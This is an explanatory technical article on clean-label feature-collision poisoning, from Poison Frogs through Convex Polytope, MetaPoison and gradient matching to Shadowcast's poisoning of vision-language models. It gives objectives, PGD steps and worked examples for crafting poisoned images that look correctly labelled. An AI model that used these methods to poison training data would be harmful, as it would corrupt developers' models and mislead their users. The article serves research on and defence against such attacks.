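# Feature-collision image perturbations in the poisoning of vision-language models

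## Vision-language models, image encoders and clean-label poisoning

Feature collision is a way of tampering with an AI model's training data using images that look ordinary. An attacker slightly changes a picture's pixel values so that the model represents it as something else. A person still sees a bowl of salad, but the model's representation of the picture is close to that of a hamburger. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method as an attack on image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied it to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about what a camera has recorded.

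### Pixels, encoders and features

A computer stores a colour photograph as an array of numbers. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, writes the array's size as H × W × C, where H is the height, W the width and C the number of colour channels, usually three (red, green and blue). In the common eight-bit format, each entry is a whole number from 0 (darkest) to 255 (brightest). Xu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, or 338,688 numbers each (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*).

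A vision encoder is a function, F, that turns this array into vectors of numbers called features. Most current encoders cut the picture into small square patches and compute one vector per patch. Many layers then update each vector using the others, so that it carries information about the whole picture as well as its own patch. For LLaVA-1.5, the result is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024).

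LLaVA-1.5 takes its image encoder from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each training step uses a batch of N pairs, which allow N × N possible pairings of an image with a text, only N of them real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairings (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) and lowers it for all the others. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved more than a billion possible pairings. This training requires no category labels such as "dog". *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that images with similar descriptions end up with similar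 features, while images with unrelated descriptions end up far apart.

Similarity between two pictures x and x′ then becomes something one can calculate. The usual measure in the poisoning literature is the ordinary straight-line distance between their features:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂

Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per picture: (0.2, 0.9) for one salad, (0.3, 0.8) for another and (0.9, 0.1) for a hamburger. The salads would be about 0.14 apart, and the first salad would be about 1.06 from the hamburger. Real features have hundreds of thousands of coordinates, but distances are calculated the same way. The space they lie in is called feature space or latent space.

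Distance in feature space measures how similar two images are to the model, which may not match how similar they look to a person. Two photographs of the same dog, one in sunlight and one in shade, can differ in nearly every pixel value and still have close features. An attacker wants an image that people would recognize as a salad but whose features are close to those of hamburger images. CLIP's training acts on a single summary vector per image, whereas LLaVA reads the vectors of the individual patches. The tendency of patch vectors with similar meanings to lie close together is therefore only a by-product of training.

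### From the picture to the answer

A typical VLM consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, as does the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers models from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters.

Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of a black sport utility vehicle and asks what type of vehicle it is. The encoder turns the photograph into 576 vectors. The language model can't use these vectors directly, because it represents words by vectors of a different length and in a different space. A small network called the connector therefore converts each image vector into one of the right length, which is 5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* describes. The language model then receives a single sequence of the converted image vectors and the vectors for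 the words of the question, and processes them all in the same way. From this sequence it predicts the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The language model therefore never receives the pixels themselves. If two different images had exactly the same features, the model could not tell them apart, because every later calculation would be the same. Nearly equal features usually lead to similar answers, but this is not guaranteed.

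Lee and colleagues tested how much recognition happens before the language model, using GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion parameters to which they attached a vision encoder through a connector of only 50 million. They trained a linear classifier on the connector's output to separate patches showing an object from the background. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all 78 layers of the language model together added at most 0.03. Lee and colleagues conclude that the concepts come from the vision side and that the language model mostly translates them into words. They tested only one system and a fairly easy distinction. If the result holds more widely, a language model has little other information to rely on when the features it receives are misleading.

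The encoder and the language model are usually trained separately, so they need further training to work together. The standard method is visual instruction tuning, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced with the first LLaVA model. Each training example consists of an image, a question or instruction about it, and the answer the model should give. Few such examples existed at the time, so Liu and colleagues gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions of existing photographs and the coordinates of the objects in them, and had it write the questions and answers. This produced 158,000 examples. In one of them, the photograph shows people in a garage with luggage and a vehicle. The question is what challenges they face, and the answer is that they have to fit all their luggage into the vehicle.

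Training on such an example means raising the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. With a₁, a₂, … for the tokens of that answer, x for the image and q for the question, the quantity to be reduced is

L = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | x, q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The formula does not account for whether the text accompanying an image is true, so the model learns to produce that text for any image with the same features.

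The success of poisoning depends a good deal on which parts of the model change during training. Liu and colleagues first trained only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the connector and the language model together on the 158,000 instruction examples. They kept the encoder frozen, with its weights fixed, in both stages. Xu and colleagues also froze it when they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on poisoned data. With a frozen encoder, an attacker can calculate an altered image's features in advance and know that the model will train on those same features. If the encoder is also trained, its features can drift from the ones the attacker calculated.

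Sources differ on whether the image encoder is usually frozen during training. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes freezing it as the current practice in fine-tuning, and counts this as a weakness. Lee and colleagues write that most current VLMs are made by training the encoder and the language model together. Qwen3-VL's developers, for example, first trained only the connector, then trained the encoder, connector and language model together on roughly a trillion tokens. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) also describes updating all parameters as the usual practice in instruction tuning. *Byte Language Models* (2026), however, follows the LLaVA recipe and keeps the encoder fixed in both stages. Results from frozen-encoder experiments therefore apply more directly to people who adapt an open model in the LLaVA manner than to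 the large developers.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means placing crafted examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines poisoning by the attacker's ability to control a subset of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. The attacker does not need access to the developer's computers. Shafahi and colleagues point out that leaving a poisoned image on the web for a data-collecting program to pick up may be enough.

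The crudest version of the attack uses mislabelled image-text pairs. To make a VLM describe junk food as healthy, an attacker could submit photographs of hamburgers and fries with texts that praise a nutritious meal full of vitamins. The model learns the false association directly from these pairs, but they are easy to catch because anyone who compares the image with the text will notice that they do not match.

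A clean-label pair is meant to produce the same result with a correct text. One example in *Shadowcast* pairs a photograph of a bowl of avocados, tomatoes and zucchini on a wooden table with a text describing a healthy meal of these ingredients. A reviewer who compares the two finds nothing wrong. The attacker has changed only the pixel values, so that the encoder gives the bowl of vegetables features close to those of a hamburger.

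Researchers use "clean-label" in two slightly different senses. For NIST, it means that the attacker does not control the labels. Shafahi and colleagues also use it to mean that the examples "appear to be labeled correctly according to an expert observer". In the attack by Xu and colleagues, the attacker supplies the texts, so the attack is clean-label only in the second sense. This second sense is the one that matters for human review, and it has since been applied to other kinds of training data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) applies it to preference data, in which annotators mark the better of two answers about an image. The marking stays correct, and only the pixels are manipulated.

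The base image, here the vegetables, is the one that the attacker alters and the reviewer sees. The target image, here the hamburger, is the one whose features the altered base image imitates. A feature collision occurs when the features of the altered base image and the target image nearly coincide. In attacks on VLMs, the original concept is the subject that the poisoned model will misdescribe, here junk food, and the destination concept is the subject that it will wrongly report, here healthy food.

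The attack makes the model give false answers about ordinary, unaltered pictures. In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the model errs only on pictures that contain a hidden trigger pattern, and in an evasion attack, the attacker alters the picture that a user submits.

### The perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

The pixel changes that the attacker adds are the perturbation. To keep the base image recognisable, the attacker sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. With x_b for the base image and x_p for the poisoned one, the condition is

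‖x_p − x_b‖∞ ≤ ε

where the symbol on the left stands for the largest difference found anywhere in the array. Xu and colleagues set ε to 8/255, that is, eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. A pixel value of 120 may then end up anywhere between 112 and 128.

A budget of this kind limits how far each value can change but not how many values change, so all 338,688 can change at once, each in its own direction. With 17 whole-number choices for a typical value, the number of permitted versions of one photograph has more than 400,000 digits. The limit also only approximates what people notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it a standard choice in research on robust models with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, where they call fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for later work.

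Trying out all the permitted versions is impossible, so attackers use projected gradient descent (PGD). For every pixel value, calculus gives the gradient: whether a slight increase in that value would raise or lower the distance between the features of the altered image and those of the target image x_t. PGD moves each value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that lowers the distance. It then returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted one. In symbols, with Π for the return to the budget:

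x ← Π [ x − α · sign( ∇ₓ ‖F(x) − F(x_t)‖₂ ) ]

Feature collision uses a minus sign in the step to lower a distance, whereas Mądry and colleagues use a plus sign to raise a classifier's error.

For example, a pixel value that was 120 in the base image may have reached 127 after earlier steps, with a budget of 8 and, for simplicity, a step size of 3. The gradient for this value is negative, which means that raising it would bring the features closer to the target, so the next step takes it to 130. The budget allows at most 128, so the attacker sets it back to 128. If the gradient had been positive, the step would have lowered the value to 124, which is within the budget. The attacker updates all the other values in the same way at once, then recalculates the gradient for the new image and repeats. Steps are much smaller in practice. Xu and colleagues began with a step of one fifth of a brightness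 level, so a value needs at least 40 steps to get from its starting point to the edge of the budget.

Calculating the gradient requires the weights of the encoder or of a sufficiently similar one. These weights are often public, and can be even when the developer keeps the language model secret. The first LLaVA models use CLIP's published encoder unchanged. The developers of Qwen3-VL started from the published weights of the SigLIP-2 encoder, but then trained it further.

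The resulting training example passes the checks a careful reviewer would think of, because the caption is true and the picture looks right. Yet a model trained on enough such examples can describe an unaltered photograph of a hamburger as a healthy meal, even though none of the poisoned captions contains that falsehood.

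## How feature collision makes a classifier mislabel a chosen image

In the original form of feature collision, the attacker wants an image classifier to mislabel a particular picture but cannot alter that picture. University of Maryland's *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), a short web account of the work by Shafahi and colleagues, describes a face-recognition gate. Guards can make people take off hats and sunglasses, so nobody can get past the camera in disguise. But if the company trains the system on photographs that its employees submit, an employee can submit an altered one. Whoever checks it sees a normal picture with the right name on it.

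The target image, whose features the attacker imitates, is also the image that the attacker wants the retrained classifier to mislabel. Attacks on VLMs target a whole subject, so the images that the model misdescribes are usually not the ones whose features the attacker imitated.

### The objective and the two steps that minimise it

A neural classifier computes features in many layers. Its final layer then combines them into a score for each category. Shafahi and colleagues write f(x) for the features that enter this final layer. With t for the target image and b for the base image, the poison is the picture x that minimises

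‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β ‖x − b‖₂²

The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the target, and making it small produces the collision. The second term is the squared distance between the pixels of x and those of the base image. Keeping it small makes x look like the base image, so that a human labeller gives it the base image's label. A larger β keeps x looking more like the base image but makes its features match the target's less closely. Unlike a perturbation budget, β does not limit how much any one pixel can change.

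The search starts from a copy of the base image and alternates between two steps, with λ for the step size:

forward: x̂ = x − λ ∇ₓ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂²

backward: x = (x̂ + λβ b) / (1 + λβ)

The forward step is ordinary gradient descent on the feature distance and ignores the base image. The backward step then takes a weighted average of the result and the base image. If a pixel value is 120 in the base image, the forward step raises it to 130, and λβ is 0.25, the backward step gives (130 + 0.25 × 120) / 1.25 = 128. This step makes larger corrections to values that have drifted further from the base image.

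The procedure is an instance of forward-backward splitting, which Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk (2014), in *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation*, explain in general form. The backward step looks for a picture that lowers the pixel penalty without moving far from x̂, which means minimising

λβ ‖x − b‖₂² + ½ ‖x − x̂‖₂²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weighted average above, except with 2λβ in place of λβ, which only rescales β. The search stops moving where the two steps cancel, and Goldstein and colleagues show that such a point satisfies the condition for a minimum. Their guarantee that the search reaches such a point assumes a convex function, but a neural network's feature distance is not convex. Attackers therefore run the steps and check how close the features have come.

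An attacker can also replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. The backward step then clips each change to that limit, which makes the procedure projected gradient descent.

Sabour and colleagues had earlier used parts of this idea to fool a classifier that had already been trained. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes how they altered a picture so that its features at a chosen layer matched those of a guide picture, while limiting the change to each pixel. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they also converted the altered pictures' features back into images, which resembled the guide pictures.

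Shortly before *Poison Frogs* appeared, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues then applied the idea to training data in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018). Their attack, StingRay, alters correctly labelled pictures to bring their features at the third hidden layer close to the target's. In their image experiment, poisons made up between an eighth and all of each training batch. This requires some control over the training process, which Shafahi and colleagues do not assume. A referee for the conference NeurIPS (2018) thought the two papers overlapped heavily and regarded the batch mixing as a flaw in StingRay's evaluation rather than in the attack. Later papers still credit the method to Shafahi and colleagues, including *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), which proposes a successor to it.

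### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier has only two features, u and v, and its final layer separates dogs from fish with a straight line. It trains on three dogs and three fish. The line that leaves the widest gap on both sides is vertical, at u = 3.5. The target, a fish outside the training set, has features (4, 4), and the classifier labels it correctly.

The attacker alters a photograph of a dog until its features are also (4, 4). A labeller marks it as a dog, and the picture goes into the training set. The old line would classify this picture as a fish, so retraining produces a new line, the diagonal u − v = 1, which now has the widest gap. In the table, a positive score means "fish" and a negative score means "dog".

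| Picture | Features (u, v) | Score before: u − 3.5 | Score after: u − v − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 1) | −2.5 | −1 |
| Dog | (1, 3) | −2.5 | −3 |
| Dog | (2, 2) | −1.5 | −1 |
| Fish | (5, 1) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fish | (5, 3) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fish | (6, 2) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Poison, labelled "dog" | (4, 4) | 0.5 | −1 |
| Target, a fish | (4, 4) | 0.5 | −1 |

The line has turned by 45 degrees. All six clean pictures are still on their own side, so the classifier's accuracy on them has not changed. The target has the same features as the poison, so both are now on the dog side. The collision does not have to be exact. A target at (4.3, 3.8) would score −0.5 and also be labeled a dog.

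The attack would fail on a fish at (6, 3). A poison placed there would be labeled a dog, and the clean fish at (5, 3) would lie on the line between it and the dog at (1, 3). No straight line can separate the two dogs from the fish between them, so the classifier would mislabel at least one training picture, possibly the poison.

### One poison against a frozen network

Such dead ends become rare when a classifier has thousands of features. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, an image classifier that computes 2,048 features per picture. They froze all its layers except the last, which they retrained to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each animal from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. This method, called transfer learning, is a common way to build a classifier from few examples.

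In each run, the researchers chose one test picture as the target, made one poison from a picture of the other animal, added it to the training set and retrained the last layer from random weights. They stopped altering a poison after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if its features came within 3 units of the target's. Three units was the smallest distance between the features of any two clean training pictures.

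They did this 1,099 times, once for every test picture, and the retrained classifier mislabelled the target every time. Its median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on the test pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, and by 0.4 points in the worst run. The boundary between dogs and fish rotated by an average of 23 degrees, measured as the angle between the final layer's weights after clean training and after poisoned training. Most of the rotation happened during the first pass through the training data.

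Shafahi and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the number of weights. Each training picture adds roughly one equation, in which a weighted sum of the picture's features must equal a value that indicates its label. With the poison included, there were 1,801 pictures and 2,048 weights to choose. A system with more unknowns than equations normally has infinitely many solutions, whatever the labels are, so training can put the poison on the dog side and still get the other 1,800 pictures right.

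They write that this works as long as no picture appears twice. It actually requires a stronger condition, that no picture's features are a weighted sum of the others' features. That condition seems to have held in practice, since the final layer classified every training picture correctly in every run. After they added cats as a third category, the attack also worked on all 100 targets they tried. Adding cats raised the number of training pictures to 2,700, but it also tripled the number of weights.

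The number of weights explains why training can fit the poison, but whether the target also gets the poison's label depends on how close their features are. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) froze a different network, ResNet-18, and retrained its last layer on 2,500 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. On clean data, this layer fitted 99.98% of its training pictures, yet feature collision succeeded in only 22% of trials, even with 25 poisons per target.

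Several conditions made the attack harder. CIFAR-10 pictures measure 32 × 32 pixels, so the attacker has only 3,072 values to adjust, and Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed each to change by at most 8/255. They also randomly cropped and flipped the training pictures, including the poisons, which disturbs a pattern fitted to exact pixel positions. The success rate rose to 93% with 250 poisons, but the whole base category contained only 250 pictures.

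Averages like these also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked CIFAR-10 pictures by how confidently models classified them correctly over many clean training runs. They then attacked the hardest and easiest pictures, again with a frozen ResNet-18 and with poisons making up 1% of the training data. Feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of the hardest pictures and 1.2% of the easiest, although the clean models ended up classifying both groups correctly. The 100% success rate on dogs and fish therefore comes from a favourable case, and Shafahi and colleagues themselves write that such a rate is not generally possible.

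### The comparison with Koh and Liang

The dog-and-fish task came from Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, who had attacked the same network a year earlier. Their method doesn't aim for a collision. It estimates how a slight change to each pixel of a training picture would alter the retrained model's error on the target:

− ∇_θ L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇_θ L(x)

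Here L is the loss, θ is the trained weights, and x is the training picture. The factor on the right describes how changing the picture's pixels changes the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how the other training pictures limit the resulting shift in the weights. The factor on the left converts that shift into a change in the target's loss. The attacker moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the target's loss, retrains the last layer and repeats.

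Koh and Liang flipped the prediction on 335 of 591 targets (57%) by altering one training image. Altering two raised the rate to 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one target. Shafahi and colleagues compared their own 100% success rate with the 57%, but their attacker adds a new image and needs access only to the network, while Koh and Liang's attacker needs the training set in order to alter an image already in it.

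The limits on visible change also differed, and a NeurIPS referee objected to the comparison for this reason. The main experiment in *Poison Frogs* limits visible change only through the β penalty. In a supplement, Shafahi and colleagues repeat the attack with a limit of two brightness levels per pixel, which they describe as Koh and Liang's limit, and again report 100%. Koh and Liang were stricter, requiring the altered picture to keep the same 8-bit representation as the original, so saving it as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the change. Feature collision may still be the stronger attack on this task, but the gap between 57% and 100% does not measure how much stronger it is.

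### Why the attack weakens when every layer trains

When the layers that produce features are frozen, as in a VLM's frozen encoder, training can move the classifier's boundary but not the poison's features. Shafahi and colleagues then tried the attack on a small version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, with every layer free to change. They took a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and continued training it on the same pictures plus one poison. The target image showed an airplane, and the base image showed a frog.

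Before retraining, the features of the poison and the airplane overlapped, so the collision had worked. After retraining, the decision boundary had hardly moved, but the poison's features were back among those of the frogs, while the airplane's were still among those of the other airplanes.

In the two-feature example, this would move the altered dog from (4, 4) back to near (2, 2). The old vertical line then fits every training picture, and nothing pushes the target across it. Shafahi and colleagues explain that the altered pixels exploit imperfections in the early layers, which detect simple patterns. Training on the poison with the label "frog" pushes the network to correct these imperfections and to separate the poison from the target, which the attacker wants it to represent alike.

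However, their two experiments differed in the network, the pictures and the number of categories as well as in the frozen layers, and the NeurIPS referee who raised this found the evidence for the contrast weak. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues holds more of these conditions constant. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 22% with frozen layers and 1.3% when networks trained from scratch, even though the attacker had 25 poisons in the first case and 500 in the second. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, the rates were 49% and 4%, with 250 poisons in both cases. Training from scratch is a harder test for the attack than retraining a finished network, because the attacker can't know what features will emerge. Still, the direction of the difference is consistent with the explanation in *Poison Frogs*.

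### Fifty poisons and a faint overlay

To keep the network from separating poison and target, Shafahi and colleagues mix some of the target's own pixels into the base image before they start the search:

b ← γ t + (1 − γ) b

Watermarking faintly overlays the target on the base image, with opacity γ. At an opacity of 30%, a pixel with value 120 in the frog image and 220 in the airplane image becomes 0.3 × 220 + 0.7 × 120 = 150. Training can no longer remove the resemblance by correcting a quirk in the network's early layers, because the picture now contains part of the airplane.

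They also use about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. To resist them all, the network would have to learn features that separate the target from 50 different frogs that each contain a trace of it. In a successful attack, training instead moves the poisons back towards the frogs, and the target moves with them. The boundary stays within a fraction of a degree of its old position, whereas in the frozen network the boundary turned.

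With 50 poisons, about 0.1% of the training set, the attack made the classifier label a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. Shafahi and colleagues ran 30 trials for each number of poisons, so this figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. The success rate rose with the number of poisons and fell when they lowered the opacity to 20%. For airplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% with random targets and 70% with the 50 airplanes the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. Like the fish at (4, 4), such pictures lie away from most others in their class, so a network can mislabel them without losing much accuracy.

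Shafahi and colleagues also tested the attack on a single target airplane, removing one part of the method at a time. The attack failed without the overlay, and it failed when they kept the overlay but skipped the search for a feature collision. It also failed when they made all 50 poisons from the same frog image. Training on many altered versions of one image, all correctly labeled, makes a network ignore the alterations. Developers use the same method to train classifiers to resist manipulated inputs.

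The overlay makes the poisons easier to see. In the example above, it changes a pixel value by 30 brightness levels, and it exceeds a budget of 8/255 wherever the two pictures differ by 27 levels or more. Shafahi and colleagues consider a 30% overlay often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 pictures and a 50% overlay noticeable. They admit the frogs with traces of airplanes don't always look clean, and find the dogs with traces of birds more convincing. They argue that a labeller who doesn't know the target and sees the poisons one by one would probably not flag them. They base this on their own judgement of small pictures and didn't test it with labellers.

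When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the attack, the alterations damaged the images more and made one cat unrecognisable. Their version used 50 poisons, a 30% overlay and randomly chosen categories, and succeeded in 92% of 100 trials. It also retrained the network for 20 passes through the data, twice as many as the original. When they limited the change to 8/255 per pixel, the success rate fell to 7%. Most of the attack's success against this fully trained network therefore depended on larger changes than later work on VLMs allows.

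Other changes to the set-up also made the attack less successful. The success rate fell to 51% when the network had first trained with a different optimiser and with randomly cropped and flipped pictures, and to 4% when ResNet-18 replaced the small AlexNet. Flipping the target image left to right before the test cut the rate to 7%, so the poisons had affected little beyond the exact picture they imitated. A new photograph of the same object would usually differ from the first by more than a flip. Koh and Liang did change the predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog, in different poses and against different backgrounds, by altering one training picture, but they had optimised that picture against all 30.

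## Surrounding the target and matching gradients in classifier attacks

Simple collision often fails when the attacker doesn't know which network the developer will use. Two networks trained on the same pictures compute different features, so a poison that coincides with the target in one may lie far from it in the other. Zhu, Huang and colleagues describe a second problem in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. Each poison has to match the target in hundreds or thousands of feature coordinates, and optimizing for this often makes parts of the target visible in the picture. When they used collision to make classifiers label a fish as a hook, one of the altered hook pictures showed almost a whole fish.

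### Several poisons around one target

The alternative that Zhu and colleagues proposed, Convex Polytope, uses k poisons and requires only that some weighted average of their features equal the target's features. With b_j for the base image of poison x_j and c_j for its weight, the attacker minimises

½ ‖f(t) − Σⱼ cⱼ f(xⱼ)‖₂² / ‖f(t)‖₂²

subject to cⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ cⱼ = 1 and ‖xⱼ − bⱼ‖∞ ≤ ε. The search alternates between finding the best weights for the current pictures and changing the pictures by one gradient step, after which it clips every pixel to the budget.

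Suppose the target is again a fish with features (4, 4), and the attacker has altered three photographs of dogs until their features are (4, 5), (5, 3) and (1, 1). With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1,

0.6 × (4, 5) + 0.3 × (5, 3) + 0.1 × (1, 1) = (4, 4)

The fish lies inside the triangle formed by the three poisons, although none of them collides with it. Any linear final layer that labels all three poisons "dog" must therefore label the fish "dog" too. For example, if the score is u − 7 and a negative score means "dog", the poisons score −3, −2 and −6. The fish scores −3, which is the weighted average of those scores with the same weights. Every linear layer gives the fish this weighted average, so the fish's score is negative whenever all three poisons' scores are negative. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the target lies outside the shape that the poisons span, some linear classifier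 gives all the poisons one label and the target another.

To attack an unknown network, Convex Polytope builds the poisons against several substitute networks at once, with separate weights for each. It also uses dropout, which switches off random neurons during the search, to vary the substitutes further. In the main test, five altered ships among 500 training pictures had to make a network label a chosen frog as a ship. The attacker had 18 substitutes, and only the last layer of the attacked network was retrained. Simple collision did not exceed a 50% success rate on any of the eight attacked networks, while Convex Polytope came close to 50% or exceeded it on most of them.

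Retraining every layer brought the success rate back to almost zero. Zhu and colleagues surrounded the target in the features of several layers at once, which raised the rate above 60% on architectures for which they had substitute models.

### Moving the target to the centre

Convex Polytope's objective reaches zero as soon as the target is inside the shape, even if it is just inside the edge. A slightly different network may then place it outside. The search for weights is also slow. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found that five poisons took about 17 hours on a graphics processor, 15 of them spent on the weights. Their attack sets every weight to 1/k and minimises

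½ ‖f(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ f(xⱼ)‖₂² / ‖f(t)‖₂²

The ordinary average of the three dogs above is about (3.3, 3), so this objective is not yet zero. If the attacker moves the first poison from (4, 5) to (6, 8), the average becomes (4, 4), and the distance from the fish to the nearest edge of the triangle rises from 0.45 to 0.70.

With equal weights, the method of Zhu and colleagues requires only the average of the poisons to match the target. This is not quite simple collision, although they describe it that way. In the example, the three poisons are still between 1.4 and 4.5 units from the fish.

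Fixing the weights cut the running time for five poisons from 1,002 minutes to 47. A slower variant, which averages several dropout draws, succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than Convex Polytope when the feature layers were frozen, and 27 points more often when every layer was retrained. To test whether centring the target explained the higher success rate, Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. More even weights generally worked better, especially on unknown architectures.

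They also addressed the problem that poisons may affect only the exact picture they imitate. They used the average features of several photographs of the same car from different angles. With frozen feature layers and the same number of poisons, using five views instead of one raised the success rate on unseen angles by over 16 percentage points, to about 50%.

Allowing larger pixel changes raised the success rate only up to a point. With five poisons, the rate was 4.5% when each pixel could change by up to 1% of the brightness range, 33% at a limit of 3% (slightly less than 8/255), and about 40% at 5%. It never rose above 43%, even at a limit of 30%.

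### Looking ahead through training

Both polytope attacks still prescribe where the poisons' features should lie. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, work directly on what the attacker wants, which is a low loss for the target with the wrong label after training. This is a two-level optimisation problem. With X for the poisons, y′ for the wrong label and θ for the network's weights:

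outer level: choose X to minimise L(t, y′; θ*(X))

inner level: θ*(X) = the weights that minimise the training loss on the clean pictures and X

Testing a single set of poisons exactly would mean training a whole network, and improving the set would mean calculating a gradient through every step of that training. MetaPoison looks only two steps ahead:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α ∇_θ L_train(X; θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α ∇_θ L_train(X; θ₁)

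X ← X − β ∇_X L(t, y′; θ₂)

The first two lines are ordinary training steps on clean and poisoned images together. The poisons' pixels affect these steps and therefore the target's loss at θ₂. The third line changes the pixels to lower that loss, and the attacker then returns them to the permitted range. Koh and Liang's influence formula estimates a similar effect for a finished model, whereas MetaPoison simulates it during training.

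The attacker doesn't know the developer's initial weights or the order of the pictures in training. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made for one network at one stage of training failed on newly initialised networks. They therefore average the target's loss over 24 networks at different stages of training, and restart each network from new random weights when it finishes.

When a finished network was retrained under Shafahi and colleagues' conditions, about 25 poisons among 50,000 pictures were enough for a 100% success rate, without any overlay of the target. In one successful attack, retraining moved the target across the boundary, although a plot of the features showed that the poisons did not overlap with the target or even lie among pictures of its class.

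MetaPoison also worked on networks trained from scratch. When Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training pictures, it succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the categories. Feature collision failed every time in their test with dogs and birds. In these tests, they allowed a change of eight brightness levels plus a small colour shift, so the total change could exceed 8/255.

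The poisons can come from the target's own class. When 10% of the training set was poisoned with altered bird images, correctly labeled "bird," all 20 test networks misclassified a target image of a bird. Feature collision can't cause this error because it gives the target the same label as the poisons, which here is the correct one.

### Matching the gradient of a mislabelled target

MetaPoison requires a lot of computation because each update simulates training on many networks. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that it takes the equivalent of nearly 9,000 passes through the training data, and replaces the simulation with a condition on a single training step.

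Suppose the attacker could add the fish to the training set with the label "dog". Training would then move the weights in the direction opposite to g_t, the gradient of the loss for this mislabelled fish. A reviewer would notice the wrong label, but a correctly labelled dog also produces a gradient, and changing its pixels changes that gradient. Gradient matching alters the poisons until their combined gradient points in the same direction as g_t. With gⱼ for the gradient of poison j under its correct label, the attacker minimises

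1 − (g_t · Σⱼ gⱼ) / (‖g_t‖ ‖Σⱼ gⱼ‖)

where the fraction is the cosine similarity between the two directions.

Suppose a network has only two weights, g_t is (3, 4), and two poisons have the gradients (1, 0) and (0.2, 1.6). Their sum is (1.2, 1.6), which points in the same direction as g_t and is 0.4 times as long. A training step on the two dogs therefore moves the weights in the same direction as a step on the mislabelled fish would, but less far. Neither dog's gradient points in that direction alone, and the objective does not require the dogs' features to resemble those of the fish. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisons' features were distributed like those of clean pictures, so filters that look for outliers did little better than chance.

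The attacker matches the gradients at one set of weights, taken from a network trained on clean data, but the developer's network passes through many other sets of weights during training. Geiping and colleagues prove that the target's loss under the wrong label falls at each step if the gradients stay sufficiently aligned and the steps are small enough. They can't guarantee that alignment, so they measured it on a ResNet-18. The average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but only in the early phase of training on clean data.

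Random cropping and flipping could still disrupt the match. Poisons made without cropping or flipping succeeded every time when the developer didn't use these changes and 32.5% of the time when the developer did. The attacker raised the success rate in the second case to 91% by also applying random crops and flips during the search.

Geiping and colleagues then changed only the objective in their method. On ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, with 1% of the images poisoned and perturbations limited to 16 brightness levels, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases, the Bullseye objective in 3.75% and simple collision in 1.25%. On a six-layer network with a limit of 32 levels, the rates were 86%, 79% and 53%. The collision objectives did far worse on the deeper network, though the stricter limit may explain some of the difference. Each rate comes from only ten targets, each tested on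 eight networks.

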